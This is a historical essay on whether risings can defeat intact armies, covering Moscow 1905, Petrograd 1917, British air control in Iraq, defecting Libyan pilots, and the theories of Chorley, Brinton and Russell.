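Kautsky, who had published Engels's introduction in *Die Neue Zeit*, was among the first to say that the Moscow rising required socialists to correct it. Lenin quoted Kautsky's article at length in *The Russian Revolution and the Tasks of the Proletariat*, written in the spring of 1906. Kautsky saw four differences between Moscow and Paris in June 1848. The workers of other Russian cities were exhausted but not beaten, the peasants supported the revolution, and the economy was getting worse instead of recovering. Fourth, the Moscow fighters had begun new barricade tactics to replace the old ones, which had ended in June 1848. Kautsky concluded that socialists had to revise Engels's opinion that barricade fighting was "over for good".

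Engels had not quite held that opinion, but in 1895 the party cut several paragraphs, including the one in which he denied it. Kautsky also drew a lot from his evidence that a handful of insurgents had held out for two weeks against modern artillery. In fact the fighting lasted nine days, and for most of that time Dubasov did not dare use much of his infantry. Small groups that fired and ran could survive in a friendly city, but they could not take it from troops who kept obeying orders.

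Lenin agreed with Kautsky about tactics. In *Lessons of the Moscow Uprising* (August 1906), he called it folly to send crowds against artillery or to defend barricades with revolvers. He wanted guerrilla units of ten, three or even two people. He also disputed an assumption behind Engels's list, that every new weapon favoured the army. He argued that the war with Japan had produced the hand grenade, factories were selling automatic rifles, and workers could learn to make bombs in large quantities.

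The right wing of Lenin's party held that nobody could fight a modern army, so the soldiers would have to become revolutionaries first. Lenin agreed that a rising was hopeless unless it affected the troops, but he denied that persuasion would bring them over all at once. He thought that once soldiers began to waver, the rebels and the government had to compete for them, and that in Moscow the government had competed harder. He described a column of soldiers that marched down Bolshaya Serpukhovskaya Street on 9 December 1905, singing the *Marseillaise*, to join the rising. The workers sent delegates to meet it, but General Malakhov got there first, made a speech, surrounded the men with dragoons and locked them in their barracks. Lenin wrote that an uprising needed "a physical struggle for the troops", and he wanted the rebels to surround officers like Malakhov with bomb-throwers.

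The story of the regiment that came out playing the *Marseillaise* may be exaggerated. Bushnell mentions it only as one of the rumours that encouraged the Bolsheviks, Lenin's wing of the party, to fight on. His evidence also counts against the advice, because bombs and bullets hardened the soldiers. Soldiers in Moscow had promised workers their support and asked them not to throw bombs. Lenin could have replied that half-hearted violence was the worst choice, since it angered the troops without convincing them that the rebels would win.

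### Petrograd in February 1917

The government had also studied 1905. By January 1917 a commission under General Sergei Khabalov, the military commander of the capital, had planned the response to another rising. The police would act first, then cossacks with whips, and infantry with rifles and machine guns only if these failed. Trotsky's *The History of the Russian Revolution* puts the garrison at 150,000 soldiers. Later historians put the number in the city itself at about 160,000 (Richard Pipes) or 180,000 (Tsuyoshi Hasegawa). The planners counted on only about 10,000 of these soldiers, along with 3,500 police.

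- On 23 February women textile workers went on strike over bread, against the advice of the local Bolsheviks, and about 90,000 people joined them. The police faced them almost alone.
- On the 24th about half the city's industrial workers were out. Khabalov sent in cavalry with whips and lances. On one avenue the officers charged into 2,500 workers, and the cossacks behind them rode peacefully through the gap in single file. One of them winked.
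- On the 25th the strike reached 240,000. Mounted police opened fire, and a cossack killed a police inspector with his sabre. Dragoons shot three people dead near the Gostiny Dvor arcade. That evening the tsar telegraphed an order to end the disorders "tomorrow".
- On Sunday the 26th the troops had strict orders to shoot, and they obeyed. By the official count they killed about forty people. The shooting was mainly the work of the regiments' training squads, which prepared men to become sergeants and were the most disciplined soldiers available.

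The Bolshevik committee in the Vyborg factory district met that evening to discuss whether to call off the strike. But a few hours earlier, workers had run to the barracks of the Pavlovsky regiment to tell the men that soldiers in their uniform were firing on the crowd. The regiment's fourth company marched out to stop the shooting and fired at mounted police on the way. Other guards soon surrounded the mutineers, and officers arrested nineteen, but twenty-one men with rifles were missing.

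On Monday morning the training squad of the Volynsky regiment, which had fired on demonstrators the day before, refused to leave its barracks. Led by a sergeant, Timofei Kirpichnikov, the men killed their commander. They could expect a firing squad unless other regiments joined them, so they ran to the neighbouring Preobrazhensky and Litovsky barracks and called the soldiers out.

The crowd armed itself during the same hours. Alexander Shliapnikov, the senior Bolshevik in the city, had refused to give out revolvers and told workers to get guns from the soldiers. Trotsky suspected that Shliapnikov had none. Workers had taken some pistols from policemen, but they got large numbers of rifles and cartridges only when mutineers opened the barracks and a crowd broke into the arsenal. The rebels' armoured cars were army vehicles too. In what was probably the biggest fight of the day, a reserve bicycle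 battalion defended its huts with machine guns until one of these cars shelled them.

Khabalov sent about a thousand men under Colonel Kutepov against the rising. The men disappeared into the crowds, and Khabalov later testified that the regiment had set out under a brave officer, "but ... there are no results". That evening the Semenovsky regiment, which had shelled Presnya eleven years earlier, joined the revolution. By night the government had no garrison left. In *The Russian Revolution* (1935), William Henry Chamberlin gives a figure of 1,315 killed, wounded or injured in the rising, about half of them soldiers and officers.

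### What had changed in the army

The Semenovsky regiment of 1917 had little in common with that of 1905 except its name. The original guards had gone to the front, leaving reserve battalions in Petrograd to train replacements. According to an essay in *Revolution and Politics in Russia*, the army had wasted the traditional core of the guards in East Prussia and Galicia between 1914 and 1916. Most of their successors were poorly trained peasants. The fourth company of each reserve infantry regiment consisted entirely of men who had recovered from wounds or illness and could expect to return to the front, which may help explain why the Pavlovsky mutiny began in a fourth company.

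Mike Haynes notes in *Arms and the People* (Gonzalez and Barekat, 2013) that 96 per cent of the Russians called up in 1914 enlisted willingly. Two and a half years later, a soldier in Petrograd who stayed obedient could expect to be sent to the trenches. In 1905 the war with Japan was over, and the government could offer mutineers better food and an early discharge. Bushnell doubts that these concessions did much by themselves, but they at least gave mutineers a reason to think they had won. In 1917 the government could not have sent the garrison home without abandoning the war.

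Monarchists later blamed the disaster on this unusual garrison. Trotsky replied that troops from elsewhere behaved no better. He cited General Nikolai Ivanov, who achieved nothing when the tsar sent him from the front with a battalion of decorated veterans. Ivanov's failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the army's high command called off the larger expedition behind him in the hope of a settlement with the politicians in the Duma, the parliament. On 2 March the front commanders advised Nicholas to abdicate, before anyone had found out whether regiments from the front would fire on Petrograd.

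### Trotsky on how soldiers come over

Trotsky accepted that unarmed or almost unarmed masses could not defeat a numerous, disciplined, well-armed and ably led force. He was interested in how such a force breaks down, and he thought the main obstacle was that soldiers do not know until the last moment how many of their comrades would follow them into revolt. In his view, workers can measure their strength by striking and marching, since the timid stay at home, but soldiers have no such test because the loyal, the rebellious and the undecided all stand in the same rank.

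A soldier who disobeys alone will probably die for it. Trotsky concluded that soldiers join the rebels when they believe the rebels are fighting to the end and may win, because only victory would save a mutineer from punishment. He illustrated this with a scene in which an officer orders a line of soldiers to fire on a crowd and they hesitate. The officer aims his revolver at the most doubtful man. If he shoots, the line closes up and fires, but if someone in the crowd shoots him first, the line breaks, and this may decide the outcome of the whole rising.

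This is close to Lenin's physical struggle for the troops, but the crowds in Petrograd were more selective than Lenin's advice suggests. They beat and sometimes killed policemen, whom they had given up trying to persuade. They took off their caps to approach soldiers, and women took hold of the soldiers' rifles and asked the men to lower them. Moscow's revolutionaries had tried to make the same distinction in 1905 but could not keep it up once the shooting started. Trotsky's explanation also fits the evidence from Piatigorsk, which he had no part in collecting. Soldiers there watched for signs of who would win, and in 1905 the signs favoured the government.

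### Luxemburg in Berlin, and the risings that followed

On 31 December 1918, weeks after the November mutinies had ended the German monarchy, Rosa Luxemburg discussed Engels's introduction in a speech at the founding congress of the German Communist Party. She read long passages aloud and said that the Social Democrats had used them for two decades to justify doing nothing outside parliament. She argued that Engels's case against street fighting assumed that anyone who became a soldier would from then on support the ruling class, and that the mutinies had shown this to be false. She excused Engels because, she said, the party's members of parliament had pressed him to write as he did.

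Luxemburg was right about the pressure on Engels but unfair about his assumption, since he had counted on socialist conscripts to change the German army. Her optimism about soldiers proved misplaced within the month. Because conscripts would not fight, the government had recruited volunteers into new units, the Freikorps, under officers of the old army. It used them to help put down a rising that began in Berlin in January 1919, and Freikorps men murdered Luxemburg on the 15th.

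The Communist International (Comintern) tried to turn such experience into a textbook. *Armed Insurrection* (Neuberg, Tukhachevsky and colleagues, 1928) combined case studies with chapters on street fighting and on subverting an enemy's army. Erich Wollenberg, one of the contributors, explained in the 1970 edition that the Comintern had invented "A. Neuberg" to hide the fact that the Red Army's staff had supplied most of the book.

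In October 1923, the German Communist leaders did not want to call a national general strike without the left-wing Social Democrats, who refused even to discuss one. They decided instead to start a "spontaneous" rising in Hamburg and see whether the rest of the country followed. Hans Kippenberger, a 25-year-old student, learned late on a Monday evening that he was to command the district of Barmbek and attack by morning. He had nineteen rifles and twenty-seven revolvers, all rusty. His men raided police stations for more weapons and fought skilfully from rooftops and side streets, but no other city rose and the police obeyed their orders. Kippenberger's men withdrew after about two days.

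In Reval, now Tallinn, a few hundred Estonian communists attacked barracks, government buildings and the station before dawn on 1 December 1924. The army stayed loyal and retook everything within hours. Wollenberg praised how the communists fought but thought the conditions for a rising had been missing, since only the party's most committed members took part. He claimed that Grigory Zinoviev, the head of the Comintern, had secretly arranged the rising because he needed a victory in his rivalry with Stalin.

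The intact-army argument predicts these defeats, but they do not show that the army's loyalty was the cause. The rebels were few, badly armed and without a mass strike behind them, and might have lost to much weaker opponents. Canton, another of the manual's cases, is better evidence because the rebels there had trained soldiers and army rifles. In December 1927 a regiment of cadets mutinied and helped the communists seize the city. The rest of the army stayed loyal, and other regiments marched back and destroyed the rebels in three days.

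### How far 1917 refutes Engels

The Petrograd rising is consistent with the exception Engels allowed for risings in which other factors offset the army's advantages. But it came at the very start of a great revolution, when he expected street fighting to be rarer than later on. He also doubted that all sections of the people would ever again sympathise with a rising, but in Petrograd students and middle-class residents joined the workers' demonstrations, and liberal politicians took over the government.

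The victory in Petrograd is weaker evidence that crowds could overcome modern weapons than it seems. Crowds scattered wherever men were willing to fire machine guns or volleys at them, on the Nevsky avenue on Sunday and outside two barracks on Monday morning. It mattered a great deal that they came back, but they did not defeat the men who were shooting. The rebels closed the gap in weapons by acquiring the army's own guns. Even Engels's point about factory-made cartridges came to apply to the government. When Khabalov gathered his last reserves on Palace Square, he had no ammunition for them and nowhere to get any.

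Engels was therefore right that insurgents win by shaking soldiers' morale, but it did not happen as he expected. Barricades and socialist recruits had little to do with it. Most of the garrison were peasants who wanted to go home. Counting disloyal regiments would not have predicted either result. No regimental commander in Moscow would vouch for his men on the evening of 2 December 1905, yet the government survived. On the evening of 26 February 1917, the troops had just fired when ordered and the tsar's ministers were taking heart, but the monarchy fell within a week.

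## Policing rebels from the air after 1920

In 1905, Russian governors with artillery needed few obedient soldiers to defeat a rising. Four years later, the English medievalist L. Cecil Jane predicted that aircraft would strengthen governments further. As the historian Brett Holman recounts in Airminded's *Counter-revolution from above*, Jane reasoned that crews flying high above a crowd could not befriend it. He also expected aircraft to belong mostly to people who disliked rebellion. He thought popular government rested on the superior force of the many and might not survive if they lost it.

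From 1922, Britain tried to police Iraq from the air, a policy it called "air control". A few Royal Air Force (RAF) squadrons were meant to replace a large army garrison. This was an early trial of the bombing plane, which Orwell would list among the tyrannical weapons in 1945, and the rebels had almost no defence against it.

### A cheaper garrison for Iraq

Britain had conquered Iraq from the Ottoman Empire in the First World War and stayed under a League of Nations mandate. In 1920 much of the country rebelled. The Ottoman collapse had left weapons across the country, and the British estimated that 17,000 of the 131,000 armed rebels had modern magazine rifles. Britain already had about 60,000 troops there and had to send nineteen more battalions. According to the military historian James Corum in *Air Control*, the campaign cost £40 million, 1,040 soldiers were killed or went missing,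 and about 8,450 rebels died.

Hugh Trenchard, the head of the RAF, offered to hold Iraq for far less money. He needed a separate role for the RAF because the army and navy wanted to take back control of military flying. He could point to Somaliland, where a handful of bombers had helped to defeat a long-standing rebel leader in early 1920 for £80,000. Most of their sorties, however, were in support of troops. Winston Churchill, the colonial secretary, took up Trenchard's plan at a conference in Cairo in March 1921. A year later he told parliament that eight squadrons would be the main force in Iraq (Hansard, 1922). They made up a third of the RAF. The air force took command in Iraq on 1 October 1922.

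The government later gave parliament yearly figures, which are also in Hansard. The battalions under British command include Indian troops and the levies, whom the British recruited locally.

| 1 April | RAF squadrons | Infantry battalions under British command | Iraqi army battalions | Cost to Britain over the next twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 5 | 43 | no figure | £20.7 million |
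| 1922 | 8 | 15 | 3 | £7.2 million |
| 1923 | 8 | 13 | 3 | £5.7 million |
| 1924 | 8 | 8 | 4 | £4.4 million |
| 1926 | 8 | 8 | 6 | £3.4 million |
| 1927 | 5 | 5 | 7 | £2.1 million |

The savings were large, but most of the troops had left before the RAF took over. Twenty-eight battalions left in the year to April 1922, when the revolt had been over for some time and the British had collected nearly 63,000 rifles. Churchill credited the extra squadrons and local forces with making these withdrawals possible, but he added that both "would be quite useless but for policy", meaning the new Arab kingdom under Faisal.

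The garrison also had to deter Turkey, which claimed the north of Iraq. In March 1923 the air minister, Samuel Hoare, admitted that he had not made the cuts he had hoped for, and blamed the lack of a peace treaty (Hansard 1923). Turkey signed one that July. In March 1924 the minister who spoke for the RAF said that the ground garrison had fallen from nine battalions to four in nine months (Hansard 1924). (His figures are lower than the table's, probably because he left out the levies.) Because the number of soldiers in Iraq depended partly on the threat from Turkey, it does not show how many men a squadron replaced in controlling Iraqis.

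### Warnings, bombs and men on the ground

When a tribe on the edge of the empire raided its neighbours or defied an official, the army usually sent a punitive expedition, a column that marched in, burned houses and crops, and left. Air control replaced the column with bombers. In 1921 an RAF officer, Wing Commander J. A. Chamier, advised choosing the most inaccessible village of the most prominent tribe and attacking its people, houses, crops and cattle day and night. After that, he thought, a threat would be enough. An early RAF draft on methods in Iraq claimed that four or five two-man planes could practically wipe out a full-sized village in 45 minutes and kill or injure a third of its inhabitants.

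After members of parliament objected, the RAF revised its instructions. Villagers would now learn from officers or leaflets what the government wanted and when the bombing would start, so that they could get out. Aircraft would then destroy houses and keep coming back, so that nobody could live or farm normally until the leaders gave in. The RAF came to call this an "inverted blockade", since it kept people out of their village instead of shutting them in. But Corum found that crews on India's Northwest Frontier often bombed without warning in the 1920s, and that 102 of the 182 bombs they dropped there in November 1928 missed the target villages.

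The RAF also needed to know which village to threaten and what its people would concede. It gave this work to special service officers, who lived among the tribes, learned Arabic and reported on them. Few airmen wanted such a lonely job, so the RAF recruited army officers as well. Newton, in *The RAF's Special Force Before the Special Duties Squadrons*, credits these officers with making the system work, and one of his examples supports this claim well.

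John Glubb, an army officer working for the RAF, went to tell some villages between Baghdad and Basra to pay their taxes or face bombing. After two days of talks, he learned that tribes upstream had taken the water, leaving the villagers no crops to sell. He told them he had also been mapping their houses as targets, but the sheikhs still refused to report to the local official. The next day Glubb led a flight over the villages, and the RAF bombed the sheikhs' houses and scattered their flocks. The sheikhs came in, and Glubb arranged a meeting with the interior minister that produced an agreement on sharing the water, so the villagers could pay their taxes. The bombing brought the sheikhs to the meeting, but the RAF could not have learned from bombing that the dispute was about irrigation.

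*The Legacy of Air Control*, a thesis from the American University of Beirut, argues that historians have also given the armoured cars too little credit. Aircraft could find a raiding party in the desert but could not disarm it. After raiders stole 250 camels in July 1927, a squadron searched for them from the air while men with machine guns waited at the wells on their route. Two armoured cars caught up with the raiders, and the crews disarmed 205 men. The levies held outlying districts and guarded airfields. Many were Assyrians, members of a Christian minority with few ties to the Arabs and Kurds they policed.

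David Omissi, whose *Air Power and Colonial Control* (1990) is the main study, concluded that by 1925 air control had preserved British influence in Iraq without the expense of an army garrison. MERIP's *David Omissi, Air Power and Colonial Control* (1992), a review of the book, adds that aircraft let governments reach deserts, swamps and mountains they had rarely controlled. Corum agrees that air control saved money and thinks bombing worked well against small raids and unpaid taxes. But he finds the effect short-lived, since tribes often resumed raiding within a year or so. They also learned to dig shelters, hide their camps and send smoke signals when planes approached.

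The British needed soldiers to put down larger rebellions. Sheikh Mahmud, a Kurdish leader, fought on for three years in the 1920s although the RAF bombed his capital, Sulaimaniya, for months. Driving him into Iran also took columns of troops and police. When he returned in 1930, the British forbade the bombing of villages because it would probably win him supporters. Corum concludes that air power alone put down none of the serious rebellions in Iraq. The RAF's claims were modest at first, and one of its officers wrote in 1922 that he did not suggest for a moment that aircraft alone could garrison a country. By 1929, however, Trenchard was proposing to replace six battalions in East Africa with planes. A history of the RAF's work in Iraq published in 1945 left out the army entirely.

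### Cities and home populations

Even Churchill's plan relied on four battalions of infantry, not aircraft, to maintain order in Baghdad. The battalions would also protect the aerodromes. When a member of parliament asked whether the air force could do that itself, Churchill replied that it was better to have some men there. A crowd in Baghdad would thus have faced infantry, much as crowds in Petrograd did.

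The army in Palestine rejected air control during the Arab revolt of 1936 to 1939, when much of the fighting took place in towns. Arthur Harris, who commanded the RAF there, wanted to drop a large bomb on each village that "speaks out of turn". The army instead brought in thousands of troops and limited the RAF to tasks such as protecting convoys. Corum thinks this spared the RAF a public failure, because crews would soon have destroyed the wrong village and the news would have spread through Palestine's good communications with the outside world.

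The British were more careful still in Ireland. Holman notes that RAF aircraft there flew unarmed for most of the war of independence, apparently for fear of hitting bystanders. In March 1921 the cabinet allowed them to use weapons, but only over the countryside and only against rebels who were attacking, were about to attack or had just attacked. But governments did consider bombing people at home. In 1917 the military authorities in Melbourne had two aeroplanes ready to frighten rioters and, if necessary, drop bombs or grenades on them. Holman infers that a government must stop regarding people as members of its own nation before it can turn aircraft on them. His cases fit that inference, but France's bombing of Damascus in 1926 shows that being in a city did not protect people whom a government already regarded as foreign subjects.

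There are also practical reasons why air control is harder to use in a capital. A tribe had leaders who could surrender for everyone and a village that its people could leave. In a capital, supporters and opponents of the government live in the same buildings, often next door to a ministry. Destroying a district from the air also cannot make its people run the trains during a strike. Bombing a city is still possible, but most of the conditions that made air control cheap are missing there.

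Iraq was also a poor test of Jane's idea about loyalty, since the British crews had no relatives in the villages they bombed. Air Commodore Lionel Charlton, the command's chief staff officer, still objected. He gave up his post in 1924 after seeing bombing victims in a hospital at Diwaniya, but the RAF replaced him and continued bombing.

### The pilots who flew to Malta

On 21 February 2011, six days after protests against Muammar Gaddafi began in Benghazi, two Libyan air force colonels landed their Mirage F1 jets in Malta. According to The Aviationist's *Two Libyan Mirages defect to Malta* (2011), they flew from a base near Tripoli to Benghazi, where the jets took on fuel and weapons, and then turned away after being ordered to fire on protesters. The Los Angeles Times' *LIBYA* (2011), relaying Al Jazeera, reported that they changed course after seeing other pilots begin to bomb.

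The evidence for the order comes mainly from the colonels, who were asking for asylum, and Holman notes that nobody seems to have confirmed similar reports of bombing in Tripoli. Their flight is certain, and it counts against Jane because they refused without having met or talked to the crowd.

Gaddafi lost two jets because of their refusal. A few days later Malta's prime minister said that a Libyan airliner, which Malta had not allowed to land, had been carrying pilots to fly the jets home. Gaddafi evidently had other pilots he trusted to fly them. Reuters reports reposted on the aviation site Scramble also say that rebels shot down an aircraft as it attacked a radio station in Misrata. Air attacks on the rebels continued until foreign air forces intervened in March. The two colonels, Ali al-Rabti and Abdullah al-Salheen, flew the Mirages back to Libya in February 2012, after Gaddafi's fall,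 according to The Aviationist's *One year after defecting from Gaddafi's regime, Libyan Air Force Mirage F1s* (2012).

In Syria the air force mostly obeyed orders. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted after the 2011 uprising, and in June 2012 a colonel flew his MiG-21 to Jordan and received asylum. But from 2012 helicopters and jets attacked rebel-held towns and city districts, and the attacks continued for years. Human Rights Watch investigated dozens of them for *Death from the Skies* (2013) and found that crews had struck bakeries and hospitals. Over Aleppo, helicopter crews dropped barrels packed with explosives and scrap metal, which took little skill to use.

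Loyal officers were probably one reason. President Bashar al-Assad's father had commanded the air force before he seized power in 1970, and the family filled the force's senior posts with people it trusted, many of them from its own Alawite minority. The air force also had a feared intelligence service. The orders also differed. The Libyan colonels had to decide within a week of the first protests whether to attack demonstrators in a city where a war had barely begun. Most Syrian pilots began bombing after a year of killing on both sides, and their targets were places the government had already lost. Soldiers in Moscow and Rostov had hardened in the same way in 1905, within days of taking casualties.

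The following inference rests on only a handful of cases and could easily be wrong. When a weapon needs few operators, fewer people are in a position to refuse to use it, and a government can choose the operators for loyalty, pay them well and watch them closely. It can also tolerate a high rate of refusal. If it has two hundred pilots and needs twenty, nine in ten can refuse. In Petrograd in 1917, by contrast, the government fell when it could not keep the loyalty of even the small part of the garrison it had counted on.

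Each refusal also does more damage. Tófalvi's point is that the damage depends on how hard a man is to replace, and this applies especially to pilots, who take years to train and may leave with the aircraft. A pilot can also escape alone, whereas Trotsky's hesitating infantryman needed his comrades to join him. These advantages for the rebels would shrink if autonomous drones replaced pilots.

Pilots are also a small part of the force a government needs. Ground crews have to fuel and arm the aircraft, and soldiers have to hold the territory that bombing clears. By the summer of 2015, Assad's government in Syria had bombed rebels from the air for three years, but it had lost the city of Idlib and was short of infantry. Assad stayed in power with help from Russian aircraft, and from Hezbollah and Iranian-organised militias on the ground, until rebels overthrew him in 2024.

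## Chorley in 1943 on revolutions and intact armies

Engels, Lenin and Trotsky all concluded that a city rising depends on what the soldiers do, but each was writing for a party that hoped to make a revolution. Katharine Chorley, a British writer and mountaineer, studied the question from outside any such party. In *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943) she compared many risings to find out what part armies played. The Spectator's reviewer called the book pioneer work in sociology, though Chorley had relied on other historians' research. Few people followed it up. In *Armies and the Art of Revolution Revisited* (2015), the sociologist Jeff Goodwin called it a "neglected classic study".

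Chorley was concerned with political freedom. In her final chapter, she asks how a modern state could build armed forces that would not "clash with the progressive drive of the community". The question follows from her thesis, because an army that can stop a revolution can also stop an elected government from carrying out reforms.

### The rule and its conditions

Later writers usually credit Chorley with the rule that no revolution succeeds against an intact army, whereas The Spectator's reviewer used the softer word "generally". Both versions have some basis, because she made a broad claim and a narrow one. The broad claim is that the political position of the armed forces, and how they act on it, generally decides whether a revolution succeeds. On this view, other causes matter largely through their effect on the army.

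Chorley made the narrow claim without the qualifier "generally", writing that insurrections cannot be "permanently won" against a professional army "operating its technical resources at full strength". In Chorley's account, they succeed only when something else cripples the army's striking power.

Chorley's wording allows for rebels to take a city and lose it again, as the Communards did, because that is not a permanent victory. It also allows for them to beat a militia or a newly raised army. An army's technical resources include its artillery, aircraft, transport and signals. It may be unable to use them fully because it is too far away, too small or under orders to hold back, so even an army whose soldiers obey every order can fail to meet her conditions. The popular summary omits the condition about resources and treats loyalty alone as decisive.

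Chorley's rule also depends on the weapons gap more than the summary suggests. She thought revolution was still possible despite modern weapons, because she saw several ways an army could lose the use of them. But she assumed that an army using them fully would win.

### How an army breaks

Chorley gave separate chapters to failure in war, the discontents of the armed forces themselves, fraternisation and the politics of armies.

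Chorley thought the last stages of a losing war gave revolutionaries their best chance. Germany in 1918 shows why. At the end of October, with armistice talks under way, the admirals planned a final attack on the British fleet, and stokers put out the fires in their ships' boilers. Within two weeks, councils of sailors and soldiers had taken over the main cities. On 9 November the high command asked thirty-nine commanders from the front whether the Kaiser could lead their troops home and retake the country by force. One said yes, twenty-three said no and fifteen were doubtful. The Kaiser left for the Netherlands the next day.

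Soldiers may also have complaints that have little to do with the crowd's. In 1789 the French Guards, the regiment that normally kept order in Paris, resented a new colonel's harsh discipline. A 1781 rule also reserved most officers' commissions for men whose families had been noble for four generations. Many guardsmen were refusing duty by late June. On 14 July some of them brought cannon to the Bastille, and the governor surrendered soon after they aimed at the gate. Governments can often settle such grievances if they notice them in time, as the Russian army tried to do in 1905.

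Fraternisation, in which soldiers and civilians make friends across the lines, works best when they already know each other. In June 1907 winegrowers in the south of France were protesting against falling prices, and troops killed several people in Narbonne. About 500 men of the 17th infantry regiment, most of them local conscripts, then mutinied and marched through the night to Béziers, where the crowd fed them. They returned to barracks within a day in return for a promise that nobody would be punished individually. The government, which had lost one regiment to fraternisation, sent the men to Tunisia and stayed in power. The army responded by posting conscripts farther from home.

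Officers can prevent a government from using its army even when the ranks would obey. In March 1914 the British government was preparing to give Ireland self-government, and Protestants in Ulster had formed an armed force to resist it. Nearly sixty cavalry officers at the Curragh camp, near Dublin, said they would accept dismissal rather than march against Ulster. Chorley called this the Curragh Mutiny. The Spectator's reviewer objected that "mutiny" was inaccurate and begged the question, and he had a point, since the officers had chosen between options their general had offered them. But ministers could no longer count on using the army in Ulster.

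### Armies that obeyed and still lost

Soldiers' loyalty explains less in some of Chorley's other cases. In the American War of Independence, the Irish War of Independence and Garibaldi's campaigns in Italy, most of the government's soldiers obeyed orders.

The British government began the American war with too few men, with about 4,000 under General Thomas Gage in Boston in the spring of 1775. In *The Anatomy of Revolution* (1938), the Harvard historian Crane Brinton was amazed at how little thought the British had given to policing before they imposed unpopular measures. He doubted that Massachusetts was beyond the control of any army, and suggested that a Napoleon in Gage's place might have changed the result. Britain later sent far larger forces, but from 1778 it was also at war with France, and the rebels won partly because a professional French army fought on their side. About half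 the troops who trapped Lord Cornwallis at Yorktown in 1781 were French, and a French fleet kept the Royal Navy from rescuing him. Britain still had more than 20,000 soldiers in America when the House of Commons voted to stop offensive operations.

In Ireland the British did not use their full force. By the summer of 1921 they had about 50,000 soldiers there against a few thousand active guerrillas. The soldiers obeyed orders, though hundreds of Irish police constables had resigned in 1920. But the RAF had flown unarmed for most of the war, and ministers were reluctant to put the whole south under martial law. Winston Churchill later wrote that crushing the rebellion would have taken 100,000 more troops and police. The government chose a truce in July 1921, and a treaty that December gave most of Ireland self-government within the empire. The force the British had held back still mattered,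 because the prime minister, David Lloyd George, got the Irish delegates to sign by threatening to resume the war.

Sicily is the hardest of these cases to fit to the rule. In May 1860 Giuseppe Garibaldi landed with about a thousand volunteers, many of them carrying old muskets. The king of Naples had some 20,000 soldiers in Palermo alone, with artillery and warships. Garibaldi entered the city with his volunteers and a few thousand Sicilian irregulars, and the townspeople put up barricades. General Ferdinando Lanza shelled them for three days and then asked for a truce, although his men had mostly fought when he let them and the rebels had almost run out of ammunition.

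In Chorley's defense, Lanza never used his full strength. The word "permanently" also makes her rule easier to defend. When Garibaldi reached Naples in September, about 50,000 royal troops stayed loyal and withdrew north. He repelled their attack but could not destroy them, and the regular army of Piedmont completed the conquest. Still, Chorley's rule understates the rebels' part in Lanza's failure. They had hidden their route to the city and attacked where the garrison was weakest.

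The sociologist Charles Tilly, in *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978), offers a way to sort such defeats. A government may lack the means to suppress its rivals, use them inefficiently or be inhibited from using them. Britain mostly lacked the means in America and was inhibited in Ireland, while Naples had ample means but used them badly. Tilly warns that the categories are hard to tell apart in practice, because inefficient governments almost always claim that they lacked sufficient means.

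### Le Bon, Brinton and Andrzejewski

Other writers made similar claims with fewer conditions. Gustave Le Bon, a French writer on crowd psychology, said in *The Psychology of Revolution* (1913) that revolutions had never happened, and never would, "save with the aid of an important fraction of the army". He thought disaffection spread among soldiers by imitation. His example was that Greek officers had copied the Turkish officers who overthrew their own government, although the two regimes had nothing in common.

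Le Bon dated the end of the French monarchy to the moment when Louis XVI's mutinous troops refused to defend him, but many other troops did defend him. Brinton points out that the king's Swiss guards proved they would die for him, or for their duty, when crowds stormed the Tuileries palace in 1792. Le Bon's rule still holds despite this mistake, because provincial volunteers and part of the National Guard were among the attackers, but the king's fall depended on more than a refusal to fight.

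Brinton compared the English revolution of the 1640s with those in America, France and Russia. He suggested, "in very tentative and hypothetical form", that governments fall to revolutionaries only after losing control of their armed forces or the ability to use them effectively. Conversely, he added, no revolutionaries have succeeded until they had the stronger effective force. In his view, governments failed to use force because a ruling class in long decline had neglected its soldiers and lost its nerve. All four of his revolutions succeeded, so he could not check whether governments that survived were any less decadent. The tsar's government survived in 1905, though it was hardly in better condition than many that fell.

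Brinton's English case also shows that loyal forces may not be enough to save a government. Charles I had devoted officers and, by Brinton's reckoning, the strongest government force in any of the four revolutions. He lost because Parliament could draw on more good soldiers. Chorley's rule does not cover this case, since England had no large standing army and both sides had to build one.

Andrzejewski's rule of 1954, that no revolt can succeed against loyal forces, is the closest to the popular summary of Chorley, and it is easier to refute than hers. Ireland separates the four versions:

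| Author | What must happen before rebels can win | Is Ireland in 1921 an exception? |
|---|---|---|
| Le Bon | An important part of the army helps them | Yes |
| Brinton | The government loses control of its forces or cannot use them effectively | No, though it is an exception to his converse, since the rebels never had the stronger force |
| Chorley | Something prevents a professional army from using its full technical strength | No |
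| Andrzejewski | The armed forces stop being loyal | Yes, unless one counts the police |

Chorley and Brinton avoid the exception by including governments that could not make full use of their armies. As a result, their terms "full strength" and "effectively" need definitions that do not depend on who won.

### Russell's fourteen rebellions

Diana Russell tried to measure military disloyalty in the fourteen rebellions she studied instead of inferring it from the result. Besides Mexico, China and Cuba, the successful rebellions were in Afghanistan in 1929, Albania in 1924, Bolivia in 1952 and Brazil in 1930. *Rebellion, Revolution, and Armed Force* also covers a fifteenth country, South Africa, which she contrasted with Cuba to ask why severe oppression had produced no rebellion in South Africa.

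By rebellion, Russell meant a violent struggle for power that threatens to overthrow a regime, so her results do not cover unarmed risings. Tilly reproduces the scale on which she scored each country's armed forces:

| Score | Degree of disloyalty | When it occurred | Share of the forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fought willingly | Never, or in the last 5% of the rebellion | Up to 1% |
| 1 | Fought unwillingly, surrendered readily | In the last 6–25% | 11–25% |
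| 2 | Stood by or ran away | About halfway through | 26–50% |
| 3 | Gave the rebels arms or information | In the first 6–25% | 51–95% |
| 4 | Fought for the rebels | In the first 5% | 96–100% |

A share of 2 to 10 percent scored half a point. Russell multiplied the three numbers and adjusted the result for countries with several armed forces or rebellions with distinct phases. The highest product is 64. An army in which 40 percent stood by from the halfway point would score 8. An army that changed sides in full on the last day of a long war would score zero, because its timing score would be zero.

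The successful rebellions had much higher average scores, and none succeeded without some disloyalty well before the end. But the two groups' scores overlapped. In Burma, where several battalions mutinied soon after independence in 1948, the rebels lost despite wide support in the armed forces. In Cuba, Fidel Castro won even though few of the dictator Fulgencio Batista's soldiers defected and those who did came over late.

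Russell's scale works poorly for short risings. The Petrograd garrison changed sides in roughly the last fifth of a five-day revolution, so it would score only 12 to 16 out of 64, although its mutiny decided the outcome. A small early mutiny in a war lasting years could score as high. Her choice of cases also partly determines the result. Army officers and state governors with their own armed police led the Brazilian revolt of 1930, so it involved some disloyalty from the start.

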